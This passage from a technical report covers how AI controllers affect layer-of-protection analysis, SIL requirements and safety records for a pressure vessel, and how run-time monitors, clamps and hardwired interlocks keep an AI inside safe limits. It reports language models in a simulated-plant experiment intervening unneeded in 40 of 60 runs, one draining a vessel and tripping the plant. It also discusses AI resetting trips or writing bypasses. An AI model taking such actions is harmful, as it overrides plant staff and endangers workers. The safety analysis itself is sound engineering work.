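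The last case is much worse. The vessel's alarm still sounds because it has its own sensor, but the layer also depends on an operator acting on it. Operators who are used to the AI correcting the pressure may wait for it to do so again. The AI may also have masked the problem by compensating for it until little time is left. Havtil concludes in *AI on the fast track* that only a detection mechanism entirely independent of the software can identify an unsafe condition the software has caused. An operator who relies on the AI's screen is not independent in this sense, even though the alarm's sensor is.

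Without the alarm layer, the SIF needs a PFD of 0.002, which is SIL 2. The existing device would have to be tested every two weeks to reach that, so the plant would have to buy better equipment or give the AI less authority. If the operator fails only in upsets that the AI causes, the figure is 205 in a million rather than 250, and the SIF still needs SIL 2. When the operator's response is partly impaired, a single PFD is hard to justify, and Jahanian recommends a fault tree for this kind of dependence.

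Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, are less concerned. They argue that if an independent safety function protects the process, unexpected AI behaviour will trigger it and the plant will lose some production, which is a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. They would also add a monitor that returns control to the old logic before the safety function has to act. Their argument holds as long as upsets are no more frequent than assumed in the LOPA. Under HSE's stricter guidance, designers should account for any failures of an ordinary control system that can raise the demand rate on a safety system. Production losses are a poor warning that upsets are too frequent. For the vessel, AI-caused upsets at a rate of two in five years, nearly all caught by an operator, would hardly trouble a production manager, but they put it over its target.

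### From low demand to high demand

LOPA multiplies the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), so twice as many demands give twice as many accidents. This proportionality holds only while demands are rare.

Take a SIF with a single channel, meaning one device with no backup. It suffers hidden dangerous failures at a rate L, technicians test it every T years, and demands arrive at random at a rate D. If the device fails at time *t* after a test, it stays broken for the remaining T − *t*. The chance that at least one demand arrives in that time is 1 − exp(−D(T − *t*)). Averaging this over all the moments at which the device could fail, and multiplying by L, gives the rate at which upsets get past the SIF:

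**accident rate = L × [1 − (1 − exp(−DT)) ÷ (DT)]**

The formula assumes that a second failure within one test interval is unlikely, and that staff repair the SIF once a demand has exposed the fault. When DT is small, the result is close to D × L × T ÷ 2, the demand rate times the usual PFD. When DT is large, the result approaches L, because a demand occurs after almost every failure before the next test. The accident rate is then almost equal to the SIF's failure rate, but does not exceed it.

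King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows how wrong the simple product can be. If a SIF fails once in 25 years, is tested yearly and faces one demand every ten years, the product gives one accident in 500 years. With 100 demands a year, it gives two accidents a year, which is impossible because the device fails only once in 25 years. King uses a curve from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, L × [1 − exp(−DT/2)], which differs slightly from the one above but has the same two limits.

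For the vessel, with L at 0.1 a year, yearly tests and the relief valve behind the SIF, the two calculations compare as follows.

| Demands on the SIF per year | Bursts by simple product, in a million per year | Bursts by full formula, in a million per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 213 |
| 1 | 500 | 368 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 801 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 950 |

Under IEC 61511, a SIF is in high-demand mode if it faces more than one demand a year. Only upsets that reach the SIF count as demands. If operators stop nine out of ten upsets, the AI and the loop together could cause ten a year before the vessel's SIF exceeded that limit. If the AI disables the alarm layer, the SIF reaches the limit at one upset a year.

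Moving from low-demand to high-demand mode can require new hardware. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) states that a SIL 2 function may consist of single devices in low-demand mode, but must keep working when one device fails in high-demand mode. To meet the vessel's target in high-demand mode, the SIF could fail dangerously no more than once in 1,000 years. That rate is just inside SIL 2, so the plant would have to install redundant devices.

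The standard lets engineers describe a high-demand SIF by either its PFD or its hourly failure rate and does not specify which to use, but the choice can change the required SIL. Lundteigen and her colleagues consider a SIF that protects a flare drum, a vessel on the line to the flare. As demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the required PFD falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The number of proof tests rises from about 4 to 36 a year, enough to wear out the equipment. The required hourly failure rate does not change. King reports a real flare drum with about 22 demands a year, for which the low-demand calculation gave SIL 2 and the high-demand one gave SIL 1.

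Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Reliability performance of safety instrumented systems*, find the boundary hard to justify, and Hokstad (2014) proposes one general expression for both sides of it. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) studied a function with two channels and found that near the boundary the PFD formulas become far too conservative, while the hourly formulas may not be conservative enough. This uncertainty has so far concerned few process plants. In the samples King collected from five groups of projects and sites, 8 of 273 SIFs were in high-demand mode. An AI that causes frequent upsets could move more SIFs into that mode even if nobody modifies them.

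### An AI that prevents upsets

The same calculation can also show that an AI lowers the risk. Suppose operators used to set the vessel's pressure by hand and caused 0.4 upsets a year, on top of the loop's 0.1. If an AI takes over from the operators and causes only 0.1 upsets a year, the burst frequency falls from 25 to 10 in a million per year, which meets the vessel's target.

The 0.09 floor limits how much of this benefit the team can count in the LOPA. If a loop is already at 0.1 and the AI halves its dangerous failures, the team still cannot enter a figure below 0.09. The plant therefore cannot use the improvement to justify a weaker SIF unless it builds the control function to the standard.

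To claim a reduction above the limit, the plant needs counts of upsets, defined the same way, from before and after the change. The counts should cover start-ups and changes of feed as well as steady running, and separate the upsets that the AI caused from those it failed to prevent. Serious upsets are too rare to show quickly whether the rate has fallen, so engineers would probably count high-pressure alarms too. If nothing had improved, a fall from 20 alarms in two years to 8 in the next two would happen about 2 per cent of the time. But an AI might smooth out the small swings that set off most alarms and still make an occasional large error. The alarm count would then fall while the risk stayed the same or rose.

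Operators also get less practice when there are fewer upsets. Ringstad and colleagues list skill loss among the risks of handing tasks to AI. If the chance that an operator fails to respond to the alarm rose from 0.1 to 0.25, the burst frequency would return to 25 in a million per year, eliminating the AI's entire benefit.

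## Can an AI function count as a layer of protection?

An AI can also help once an upset has started. It might correct a set point, warn operators before the alarm sounds, or advise them on what to do. If a LOPA team counted that help as a layer with a PFD of 0.1, the calculated accident frequency would fall tenfold, and the plant might avoid buying a better SIF. Few AI functions qualify, mainly because they tend to share sensors, computers and operators with safeguards that the team has already counted.

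### The four tests

The Center for Chemical Process Safety has four classic tests for an independent protection layer (IPL):

- **Independence:** the layer works whatever the initiating event and the other layers have done.
- **Specificity:** engineers designed it to stop a particular kind of accident.
- **Dependability:** the plant has evidence for its PFD, which is usually 0.1 or lower.
- **Auditability:** someone can inspect and test it to confirm that it still works.

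Marszal of Kenexis uses a longer list of seven criteria, which includes management of change and protection against tampering. The vessel's relief valve passes easily. It shares no parts with the control loop, it serves one purpose, failure data for similar valves goes back many years, and technicians can test it on a bench. The three kinds of AI assistance do less well.

| Test | AI early warning | AI that corrects set points | AI advice during an upset |
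|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Usually reads the control system's sensors and relies on the same operator as the alarm | Acts through the control loops, so it is useless if the relevant loop has failed | Relies on an alarm, a screen and an operator that the LOPA already counts |
| Specificity | Poor if it only flags "abnormal", better if engineers trained it on named faults | Poor, since its main job is to run the unit | Reasonable for upsets that have a written procedure |
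| Dependability | Many results from simulators, few from real plants | Very few trials | Depends on how often the advice is right and what operators do when it is wrong |
| Auditability | Engineers can replay recorded faults, but there is no single trip point to check | Engineers can rerun simulated upsets after each change to the model | Difficult if the same question can get different answers |

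Set-point correction does not work in the vessel example because the upset starts when the pressure loop fails. An AI that can act only by giving that loop new set points can then do nothing. Set-point correction could still help with an upset that has another cause, such as a blocked outlet, if the AI lowered the feed through a loop that still worked.

Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested this kind of correction on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a test case since the 1990s. Language models could move nine set points, switch on ready-made control loops or start approved procedures, but they couldn't move valves directly. An emergency trip ended 15 of 39 test runs with only basic control running, and none with the best-performing setup of Claude Sonnet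 5 in charge. But the plant's conventional advanced control and a simple table of nine alarm-response rules also avoided every trip.

Claude handled all 15 runs in which an upset would otherwise have tripped the plant, which is impressive but weak evidence for a PFD. At 95 per cent confidence, 15 successes out of 15 rule out only PFDs above about 0.18. Supporting a PFD of 0.1 takes 29 successes in a row. The 15 runs also covered only five different upsets, each run three times. In addition, Alhazmi gave the models a forecast that started from the exact state of the simulated plant, which no real plant can provide.

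Across four setups using three families of models, the models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action. One intervention drained a vessel and tripped a plant that would have settled by itself. If a protection layer can start upsets, the analysis should also count its unneeded interventions as initiating events.

### How much credit the control system can earn

IEC 61511 limits what a team may claim for any safeguard that runs through an ordinary BPCS, with or without AI:

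1. A BPCS layer can have an RRF of at most 10. A larger claim requires a function built to the safety standard.
2. A scenario can include at most two BPCS layers.
3. If a BPCS failure starts the scenario, only one BPCS layer can count.

Marszal illustrates these limits with a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Two safeguards run through the control system: an automatic rule that turns the flame to its minimum when the flow is low, and a tube temperature alarm that prompts the operator to act. Both count if a pump failure stops the flow, but only one counts if the flow control loop fails. It has to be the alarm, because the automatic rule uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

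A strict reading of independence would allow only one item per scenario to pass through the BPCS, which the committee considered too restrictive. Marszal's fault trees support the compromise. They show that two BPCS layers can together reach an RRF of 100 if they share only the central processor and have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves. A third layer cannot bring the total to 1,000 because the shared processor fails too often.

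A backup processor does not remove the limit. In most control systems, it takes over only when the system detects a fault in the main processor, so an undetected fault still disables the protection. If the backup is a second server running the same AI model, it will probably also make the same mistake on the same data.

In the vessel example, the failed pressure loop takes one of the two BPCS places and the operator's alarm takes the other. If the team nevertheless counted an AI warning as a further factor of 10, the calculated burst frequency would fall from 5 in a million per year to 0.5. The vessel would then appear to meet its target of 10 in a million even without the SIF. If the plant removed the SIF on that basis and the AI warning turned out to add nothing, the real frequency would be 100 in a million.

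Putting the AI on a separate server doesn't necessarily free it from these limits. Engineers also have to look for shared networks, databases, engineering tools and operator screens, and most AI warnings use several of these.

### When two layers share a part

Sharing a single sensor can undo much of the benefit of a second layer. Take an alarm and an AI warning that each have a PFD of 0.1 and read the same sensor, which has a PFD of 0.02. Call the PFD of each layer's remaining parts *u*. A layer works only if both the sensor and those parts work, so

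**1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − u) = 0.1**

which gives *u* ≈ 0.082. Both layers fail if the sensor fails, or if the sensor works and both sets of remaining parts fail:

**0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082² ≈ 0.027**

The two layers together have a risk reduction factor (RRF) of about 38. Multiplying their probabilities of failure on demand would have given 0.01, an RRF of 100, but the layers share a sensor that causes most of their joint failures. If that sensor's failure also started the upset, neither layer works and the RRF is 1.

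An operator can be a shared part too. Suppose the AI warning has its own sensor and screen but goes to the same person who answers the alarm. If that person responds to neither message in 5 per cent of upsets, perhaps because of a crisis elsewhere, the same calculation gives a joint PFD of about 0.053. The alarm alone had a PFD of 0.1, so adding the AI warning cuts the frequency of bursts by a little less than half, which is worth having but far less than a factor of 10.

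Some dependencies are harder to see on a drawing. Marszal points out that two pressure or flow transmitters with separate connections to the pipe can plug at the same time, because the same fluid runs past both. Markussen and colleagues note that a manual override is not an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. In Alhazmi's experiment, the AI planned its moves with the same simulator that checked each one before the plant carried it out. Alhazmi acknowledges this common dependence. A mistake in the simulator could cause errors in both the AI's plan and the check on it.

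Independence is especially hard to achieve for AI warnings. A model often detects faults early because it compares many measurements across the plant, but the more measurements it uses, the more likely it is to share a sensor with another layer of protection.

### The operator as a layer

The vessel's LOPA gives the operator's response a PFD of 0.1, which Wen also lists as typical. To succeed, the operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, and take the right action early enough for the process to respond. If the pressure in the vessel takes 15 minutes to climb from the alarm to the SIF's trip point, a possible timetable would be:

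| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 |
| Diagnose the cause | 8 |
| Close the valve | 3 |
| Pressure stops rising | 2 |
| Total | 14 |

This leaves one minute to spare. An AI might reduce the diagnosis to two minutes or give a warning before the alarm. In its pilots, Honeywell's platform gave warnings an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm. An AI could not make the valve close faster or shorten an operator's walk to it.

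Experiments do show faster responses. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people to run a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed the results of 87. Most were chemical engineering students. One group had unfiltered alarms, another had prioritised alarms, and a third also had procedures on screen. A fourth had the same support as the third, plus an AI that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the recovery steps. The last two groups, with 21 people each, differed only in the AI.

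In two scenarios, a methanol tank was losing pressure, in one because a controller failed and in the other because the nitrogen supply failed. The AI group reacted and recovered significantly faster in both, and had fewer alarms. The hardest scenario combined a fault in the reactor's cooling with a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The AI group acknowledged more alarms in that scenario, but there was no other significant difference between the groups.

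The measure closest to a PFD is the error rate, the share of participants who failed to bring the plant under control. The AI did not change it significantly in any of the three scenarios, but with only 21 people in each group, even a halving of the error rate might not have been statistically significant. Prioritising the alarms, which needs no AI, did reduce errors in the alarm flood (p = 0.034), though with dozens of comparisons, one such result may be due to chance.

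*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups, 47 people in all, running the same simulated plant with or without AI advice. The AI group responded faster and reported a lower workload, but its recovery results were about the same and its overall performance score was lower. Its members also rated lower on situational awareness (their grasp of what the plant was doing), although the paper's abstract reports an increase. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the AI's suggestions more than at the written procedure.

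This attention to the AI did little harm in the experiment because the researchers had designed its advice to be close to optimal. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people would follow bad advice. Its sessions were also too short to show whether operators lose skill over months or years of relying on an AI. Markussen and colleagues conclude from a literature review that operators who keep accepting a system's proposals can become "button pushers" who no longer monitor it adequately. They may then be unable to act as an independent barrier. This warning is plausible, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that a LOPA team could use.

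### Whether better advice can raise the credit

LOPA gives credit for fewer failures, so a faster response counts only if it prevents some failures. Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a support system helped 32 graduate students identify the right procedures for a nuclear plant and reduced their errors by 25 per cent. If advice reduced the vessel operators' failures by the same proportion, their PFD would fall from 0.1 to 0.075, and the burst frequency from 5 to about 3.8 in a million per year. This improvement is small compared with the powers of ten that LOPA mostly uses. The alarm also passes through the control system, so the layer could not be credited with an RRF above 10.

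Wrong advice could cancel the gain. In an illustrative case, operators fail in one upset in 10 without advice, one in 20 with correct advice, and three in 10 with wrong advice. The AI would have to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. Claude's final diagnosis in Alhazmi's experiment was right in 26 of 39 runs, or two-thirds. At that rate, the operators' PFD would rise from 0.1 to 0.13. Its first diagnosis, which would matter most to an operator with 15 minutes, was right in only 10 of 39 runs, which would raise the PFD to 0.24. These results depend heavily on the assumed failure rate with wrong advice, which neither operator experiment measured.

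Faster diagnosis could make a bigger difference where the operator's response currently gets no credit. If the pressure took only 10 minutes to reach the trip point, the 14-minute response above would be too slow to count. With a two-minute diagnosis, the response would take 8 minutes, and the team could consider a risk reduction factor of 10 for the operator and the AI together. The AI would then be part of that layer, so the plant would have to test it, control changes to it, and drop the credit whenever it was out of service. The layer would still have to fit within the BPCS limits.

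### The case for credit, and the detection results

The best argument for giving AI credit is that it can detect problems the other layers miss. An ordinary alarm sounds when one measurement crosses its limit, but a trained model can detect that several measurements are inconsistent while all of them are still within their limits. For example, if the vessel's pressure sensor got stuck at a normal value, its alarm would not sound, but a model might detect that the flows and temperatures no longer matched the reading. Giving such a model no credit makes the LOPA overstate the risk and gives the plant less reason to install it.

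Recent results on simulated plants support this argument. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (Amblard, Groll and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned readable rules for spotting failures in a simulated ethylene oxide process, such as a leak or a cooling valve stuck closed. Its score measures how reliably it ranked runs with a given failure above runs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six failures that no single sensor reveals directly, the model averaged 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for five standard methods. The score was 0.81 with data from 2 seconds after the failure and 0.98 after 20 seconds.

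The same study suggests a possible solution to the independence problem. When the model could read only two instruments, its score fell only slightly, to 0.90. A plant might therefore be able to give a detector a few sensors of its own without losing much performance. Readable rules would also help with auditability, because an engineer could check what should trigger each warning.

Results on the Tennessee Eastman process vary more.

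- *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.896, the best of the methods it compares. F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were real, and 1 is perfect.
- *LaplaceDiag* (2026) reports the right valve in 248 of 249 tests for one fault and all 249 for another. Each estimate used 19.2 hours of data, which suits slow deterioration but not an upset that leaves 15 minutes to act.
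- *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports an average of about 0.77 over all 20 faults, on a ranking score like Amblard's. Most studies leave out three faults that researchers widely regard as undetectable, which makes published averages look better.

Detection is harder on real plants than on simulated ones. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on recordings from a simulated chemical plant and a real sodium facility. Blakely added artificial disturbances modelled on cyberattacks rather than ordinary faults, and allowed each detector false alarms on at most 0.1 per cent of normal data. On the simulator, conventional statistical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real facility, and neural networks did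 worst. Blakely also describes earlier tests by Hartung and colleagues of 30 methods on ordinary faults. The methods' scores on two real pilot plants were far below those usually published for the Tennessee Eastman simulator, and no method was consistently best.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is high for a control room. A detector that made one judgement a minute would average 1.4 false warnings a day. Since the vessel's pressure loop fails once in ten years, operators would see about 5,000 false warnings for each real failure. They would probably stop taking the warnings seriously long before a real one occurred.

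A high detection score is therefore not a PFD. To derive a PFD from it, engineers need to know how often the detector catches this particular fault in this plant with enough time left to respond, and how often the operator then believes it. Real examples are scarce, and *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) notes that pilot plants typically lack data labelled to show which periods were faulty.

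### Counting the benefit as fewer demands

A plant can benefit from an AI warning without listing it as a layer of protection. If the warning lets operators deal with problems early, fewer upsets develop, and the plant can measure the reduction.

Suppose deposits block the vessel's outlet 0.3 times a year. With the same alarm, relief valve and SIF as before, this row of the LOPA contributes 15 bursts per million years. Now suppose an AI detects the build-up weeks ahead, operators clean the outlet, and blockages fall to 0.1 a year. The row then contributes 5 bursts per million years. The minimum of 0.09 a year for control system failures doesn't apply to a blocked outlet, so the team can enter whatever frequency its records support.

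Collecting those records from one vessel would take many years. At a site with 20 similar outlets, engineers would expect 18 blockages in three years at the old rate and 6 at the new one. If the AI had made no difference, chance would produce so large a fall only about 1 per cent of the time. Engineers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a cleaner feed.

This figure comes from the plant's own operation, so it already reflects the AI's missed faults, its false alarms and the operators' habits. The team doesn't have to prove that the AI is independent of the alarm to use this figure, but it must still check that the AI hasn't made operators worse at answering the alarm. The lower frequency holds only while the AI stays in use and works as well as it did when the plant collected the data. If the team enters the lower frequency, it cannot also add the same AI warning as a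 layer on that row, because that would count the same prevented accidents twice.

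## What does the record of a safety function forbid an AI to change?

An AI that gets no credit in the LOPA can still weaken the protection layers that are credited. To prevent this, engineers can start from the safety requirements specification (SRS). IEC 61511 lists 29 items for the SRS to cover, including the assumed demand rate on each SIF. The list doesn't mention AI. Most of the items describe something an AI could change, either directly or through how it runs the plant, and each of those implies a limit on the AI.

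Someone has to write these limits down, because an ordinary safety requirements specification (SRS) rarely includes them. Jahanian (2025), in *What was Said, What was not Said*, observes that specifications in the process industry state what the system must do but seldom what must not happen. Engineers specify the pressure at which a valve closes, but few would add that nothing may send a reset while the pump is in emergency shutdown. They often assume that suppliers know about such faults from experience, but a supplier of safety controllers has no experience with a particular plant's AI.

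### From SRS fields to limits

An AI that works through the control system has no legitimate way to change a trip point, though it may read one. Under IEC 61511, the operator's interface must not allow changes to the SIS program, and engineers may open write access only through a separate maintenance interface, under formal control.

Signals from the control system to the SIS need more care. Some trips would prevent a plant from starting, so the SIS overrides them during start-up. If the override depends on a start-up signal from the control system, an AI that can write that signal can switch off a trip without changing the trip itself. The standard requires the plant to confirm that such information is correct and to ensure that wrong data cannot compromise safety. The safest course is to prevent the AI from changing any signal that the SIS reads.

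Bypasses have the most detailed rules. A plant may keep running with a SIF device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown the substitute measures to be adequate. Every bypass needs authorisation, a log entry, a visible indication and a maximum duration. An AI's advice can also cause trouble. If the AI attributes a high reading to a sensor fault, it might suggest a bypass to maintain production, and an operator who agreed would be relying on a judgement that the hazard analysis did not cover.

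After a trip, the process has to stay in its safe state until a reset, unless the SRS specifies otherwise. Some specifications allow automatic resets, but a manual reset gives someone the chance to find the cause first. An AI that reset the vessel's SIF to resume production could send gas back into a vessel whose control loop was still broken. The plant also normally needs a manual shutdown, such as an emergency button, that works without the SIS logic controller. No AI output should be able to delay or cancel this shutdown.

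The safe-state field can restrict an AI even when each of its actions looks cautious. The safety requirements specification (SRS) has to identify states that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as several units releasing gas to the flare at once. An AI that coordinates those units needs a limit on their combined release.

### A specimen record for the vessel

The record below continues the vessel example with illustrative figures. The last three columns, which apply the standard's rules to an AI, are not part of a normal SRS.

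| Field | Entry for the vessel's SIF | AI may read | AI may recommend | AI may never write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Feed shutdown valve closed, pressure no longer rising | Valve position | Steps that keep the feed off | A command to this valve |
| Demands | Pressure loop failures that the operator doesn't stop, 0.01 a year | Trips and their causes | A review of the LOPA | The assumed rate |
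| Trip point | 20 bar, sensor error up to 0.1 bar | Trip point and pressure | A formal change request | Trip point, range or calibration |
| Response time | 1 minute from trip point to closed valve | Measured closing times | Repair of a slow valve | A delay or filter on the signal |
| Operating modes | Active in all modes, including start-up | Current mode | A delay to start-up | Any mode signal the SIS uses |
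| Bypass | At most 8 hours, set point at or below 14 bar, an operator watching the pressure | Status and time left | Ending the bypass | A bypass or a forced signal |
| Reset | By hand, once the operator knows the cause | Whether a reset has taken place | Checks to make first | The reset |
| Manual shutdown | Button wired to the valve | Whether someone has pressed it | Pressing it | Anything that blocks it |
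| Interfaces | SIS sends status to the control system and accepts nothing back | All status data | A repair when data stop arriving | Any value in the SIS |
| Proof test | Yearly, for SIL 1 and a PFD of 0.05 | Dates and results | An earlier test | A later date |

In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, Marszal calls it malpractice to repeat all 29 items for every SIF. He treats trip points and sensor accuracy as properties of the instruments and would put them on the instruments' data sheets. This arrangement would also suit an AI check, because storing each trip point in only one place prevents conflicting copies.

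### The highest set point the AI may use

The table forbids the AI to change the trip point, but it doesn't show how close to the trip point the AI may run the vessel. That depends mainly on the operator, whose response keeps demands on the safety function down to the 0.01 a year in the record. The operator needs 14 minutes from the alarm, as in the earlier timetable, so the alarm must sound at least 14 minutes before the pressure reaches the trip point. The set point must be far enough below the alarm level that normal pressure swings don't set off the alarm.

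**highest set point = trip point − (fastest pressure rise × response time) − measurement errors − normal swing**

If the pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar a minute, it can climb 2.8 bar in 14 minutes. The trip sensor may read 0.1 bar high and the alarm sensor 0.1 bar low, which would narrow the gap between them by another 0.2 bar. The alarm should therefore be set at 17 bar, 3 bar below the trip point. Below the alarm, engineers allow 0.5 bar for normal swings, 0.1 bar for error in the control sensor and 0.1 bar for error in the alarm sensor. The alarm sensor's error counts a second time because it could read high or low.

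**20 − (0.2 × 14) − 0.4 − 0.5 = 16.3 bar**

Engineers have to assume that the control system does nothing to help when they calculate the fastest rise. In a case study of a refinery steam system in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue*, the engineering company Fluor applies this rule when testing whether the safety system is fast enough. The plant therefore can't justify a higher set point by arguing that the AI would cut the feed in time.

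The SIF's response time matters once the pressure passes the trip point. If the vessel's design allows 22 bar and the trip sensor reads 0.1 bar low, the SIF has 1.9 bar, or 9.5 minutes, in which to act. A common rule of thumb, discussed in a note by Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC), is that a SIF should use less than half the time available. The vessel's SIF needs one minute. For the steam system, PTQ gives an estimate of 15 to 60 seconds.

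The limit of 16.3 bar holds only for the feed rate that engineers assumed, so the AI needs a limit on feed as well. If the outlet closes, the pressure rises at a rate roughly proportional to the feed, so an AI that raised the feed by half would increase the fastest rise to 0.3 bar a minute. The highest set point would then have to fall to 14.9 bar and the alarm to 15.6 bar. With the alarm still at 17 bar, the operator would have about nine minutes for a 14-minute task, even if the AI never exceeded its pressure limit.

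### Why a LOPA assumption binds as firmly as a trip point

If the operator can't respond in time, the alarm layer's PFD rises from 0.1 to 1, and the burst frequency rises from 5 to 50 in a million per year. If someone sets the trip point too high to protect the vessel, the SIF's PFD becomes 1 and the frequency rises from 5 to 100 in a million. Either change puts the frequency above the target of 10 in a million. A tenfold error in any term of the calculation makes the frequency wrong by a factor of ten.

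A password or key protects a trip point, but usually not the assumptions in the record. A manager who gives one operator two units to watch because the AI has made the work easier may remove the alarm layer without changing any equipment. An AI that causes frequent upsets raises the demand rate, even if each of the thousands of set points it changes stays within limits.

Assumptions about where people are can fail less obviously. Suppose the company's target concerned deaths rather than bursts, and the LOPA team assumed that someone is near the vessel a tenth of the time. Five bursts in a million years would then mean 0.5 fatal bursts. If an AI sends a technician to check the vessel whenever the pressure is abnormal, someone may be there for nearly every burst, and the number of fatal bursts could approach 5.

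IEC 61511 makes the plant responsible for these assumptions. Staff must compare the actual demand rate on each SIF with the assumed one, and the people in charge of operations and maintenance must review whether assumptions such as occupancy still hold. Management of change must cover changes outside the SIS that affect what the SIS has to do; the standard's examples are a redesigned control system and different staffing. For the vessel, even one genuine trip in the AI's first year would be a reason to investigate, because the chance of that is only about 1 per cent at 0.01 demands a year.

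### Records that software can read

Software can apply these limits only if the record is structured data rather than a PDF or a spreadsheet. The Industrial Digital Twin Association (IDTA) publishes templates for such data, called submodels. They are parts of the asset administration shell, a standard digital record of a piece of equipment. Lee, Lundteigen and colleagues (2025), in *IEC common data dictionary for functional safety in the process industries*, report that IDTA approved a working group on safety instrumented systems in July 2024.

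*APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026), a presentation of the Norwegian research project behind much of the work, reports that the group had developed four templates by March 2026. They cover the SIF, the SIS device, the whole SIS and the equipment it protects. The device template has places for demands, bypasses, proof tests and failures. IDTA's register, *AAS Submodel Templates*, still lists the SIF template as in development. An older IDTA template, *Functional safety for safety-relevant devices* (2022), is for machinery safety, despite its general title. Lee and colleagues found that the property list behind it lacks the demand rate and the PFD, among other things.

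Shared definitions matter as much as the format. For example, PTQ quotes an IEC definition that measures "process safety time" from the failure of the process or its control system, whereas InstMC measures it from the trip point. For the vessel at 16.3 bar, the first definition gives 28.5 minutes to reach 22 bar and the second gives 10. Software that used the first figure where the second was meant would allow almost three times as long as it should. According to Kenexis, the IEC 61511 committee is abandoning the term.

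With agreed data, a program could check each action that the AI proposes:

1. Find the equipment the action affects and the SIFs that protect it. The template for protected equipment holds these links.
2. Reject any write to the SIS, whatever the value.
3. Read the operating mode and bypass status, and select the limits that apply.
4. Compare the proposed set point and feed with those limits.
5. Log the decision and the version of the record behind it.

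The program would accept a set point of 16.2 bar in normal running but reject it during a bypass, when the limit is 14 bar. It would reject a 50 per cent increase in feed at any set point until engineers had recalculated the limits. To check the demand rate, it would need to keep a running count of demands, since no single action reveals the rate. It could not check some requirements at all. Jahanian gives the example of reducing common cause failures as far as practically possible, which an expert has to judge.

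Nobody appears to have published a test of such a check on a plant's AI. Lundteigen and Håbrekke describe one pilot that moved the records of 15 SIFs from Castberg, a Norwegian offshore field, between engineering programs, and a second that shared failure data from operation. In the first pilot, it took effort to adapt each program and to describe how several sensors vote on a trip. Lundteigen and Håbrekke mention AI only as something that structured data could make more useful later. The check would also need a separate mechanism to enforce its decisions.

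### When the record is out of date

Suppose an inspection finds corrosion, and the plant lowers the vessel's trip point from 20 to 19 bar but leaves the record and the alarm as they were. The program would keep approving pressures up to 16.3 bar, although the correct limit would be 15.3 bar. The operator would have nine minutes to respond instead of 14, so the alarm layer would no longer qualify for its credit, yet the log would show every action as approved.

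Such mismatches are easy to create. *NE192 “Functional Safety Information Model” is newly published*, from NAMUR, the process industry's association of automation users, notes that engineers often keep risk assessments, SIL calculations and test plans in separate tools, and that updating them all takes a lot of manual work. NAMUR's information model is meant to connect them. A connected record can still be wrong, for instance if a technician bridges a trip with wire and forgets to log the bypass.

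The program could catch the wrong trip point by reading the live value from the logic controller and refusing every change while that value differs from the recorded one. It could check the valve's recorded closing time against the latest test in the same way. But no instrument measures the operator's response time, recorded as 14 minutes. If new duties had stretched it to 20 minutes, only a timed drill or a real upset would reveal the change. The highest set point for the original vessel would then be 15.1 bar, but the program would still approve set points up to 16.3 bar.

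## How is an AI controller held inside safe limits, and why are some interlocks hardwired?

Checking an AI's proposed action against the safety record helps only if the plant can also enforce the result. Engineers can do this in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. The methods differ mainly in how much the enforcing system has in common with the AI.

| Arrangement | What it does on the vessel | What can defeat it |
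|---|---|---|
| Limits inside the model | Training teaches the AI to avoid high pressures | Conditions that the training missed |
| Clamps in the BPCS | The control system refuses set points above the limit and sudden changes | A permitted value that is wrong at that moment |
| Run-time monitor | Returns the set point to conventional control as the pressure nears the alarm | A late switch, or a fallback that cannot recover |
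| Separate SIS | Closes the feed valve at 20 bar | Hidden hardware failures, software errors, tampering |
| Hardwired or mechanical protection | A pressure switch cuts the current to the valve, or a relief valve opens | Hidden mechanical failures, a wrong setting |

### Limits in the model and clamps on its output

Engineers can train a controller to avoid dangerous states by lowering its score whenever it gets close to one. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes hard safety, where a controller stays within a limit at every step, from statistical safety, where it does so on average. Process plants typically need hard safety, but the standard training methods mainly provide statistical safety. An average can hide a disaster, since a vessel that spends 999 days at 15 bar and one day at 25 bar averages 15.01 bar.

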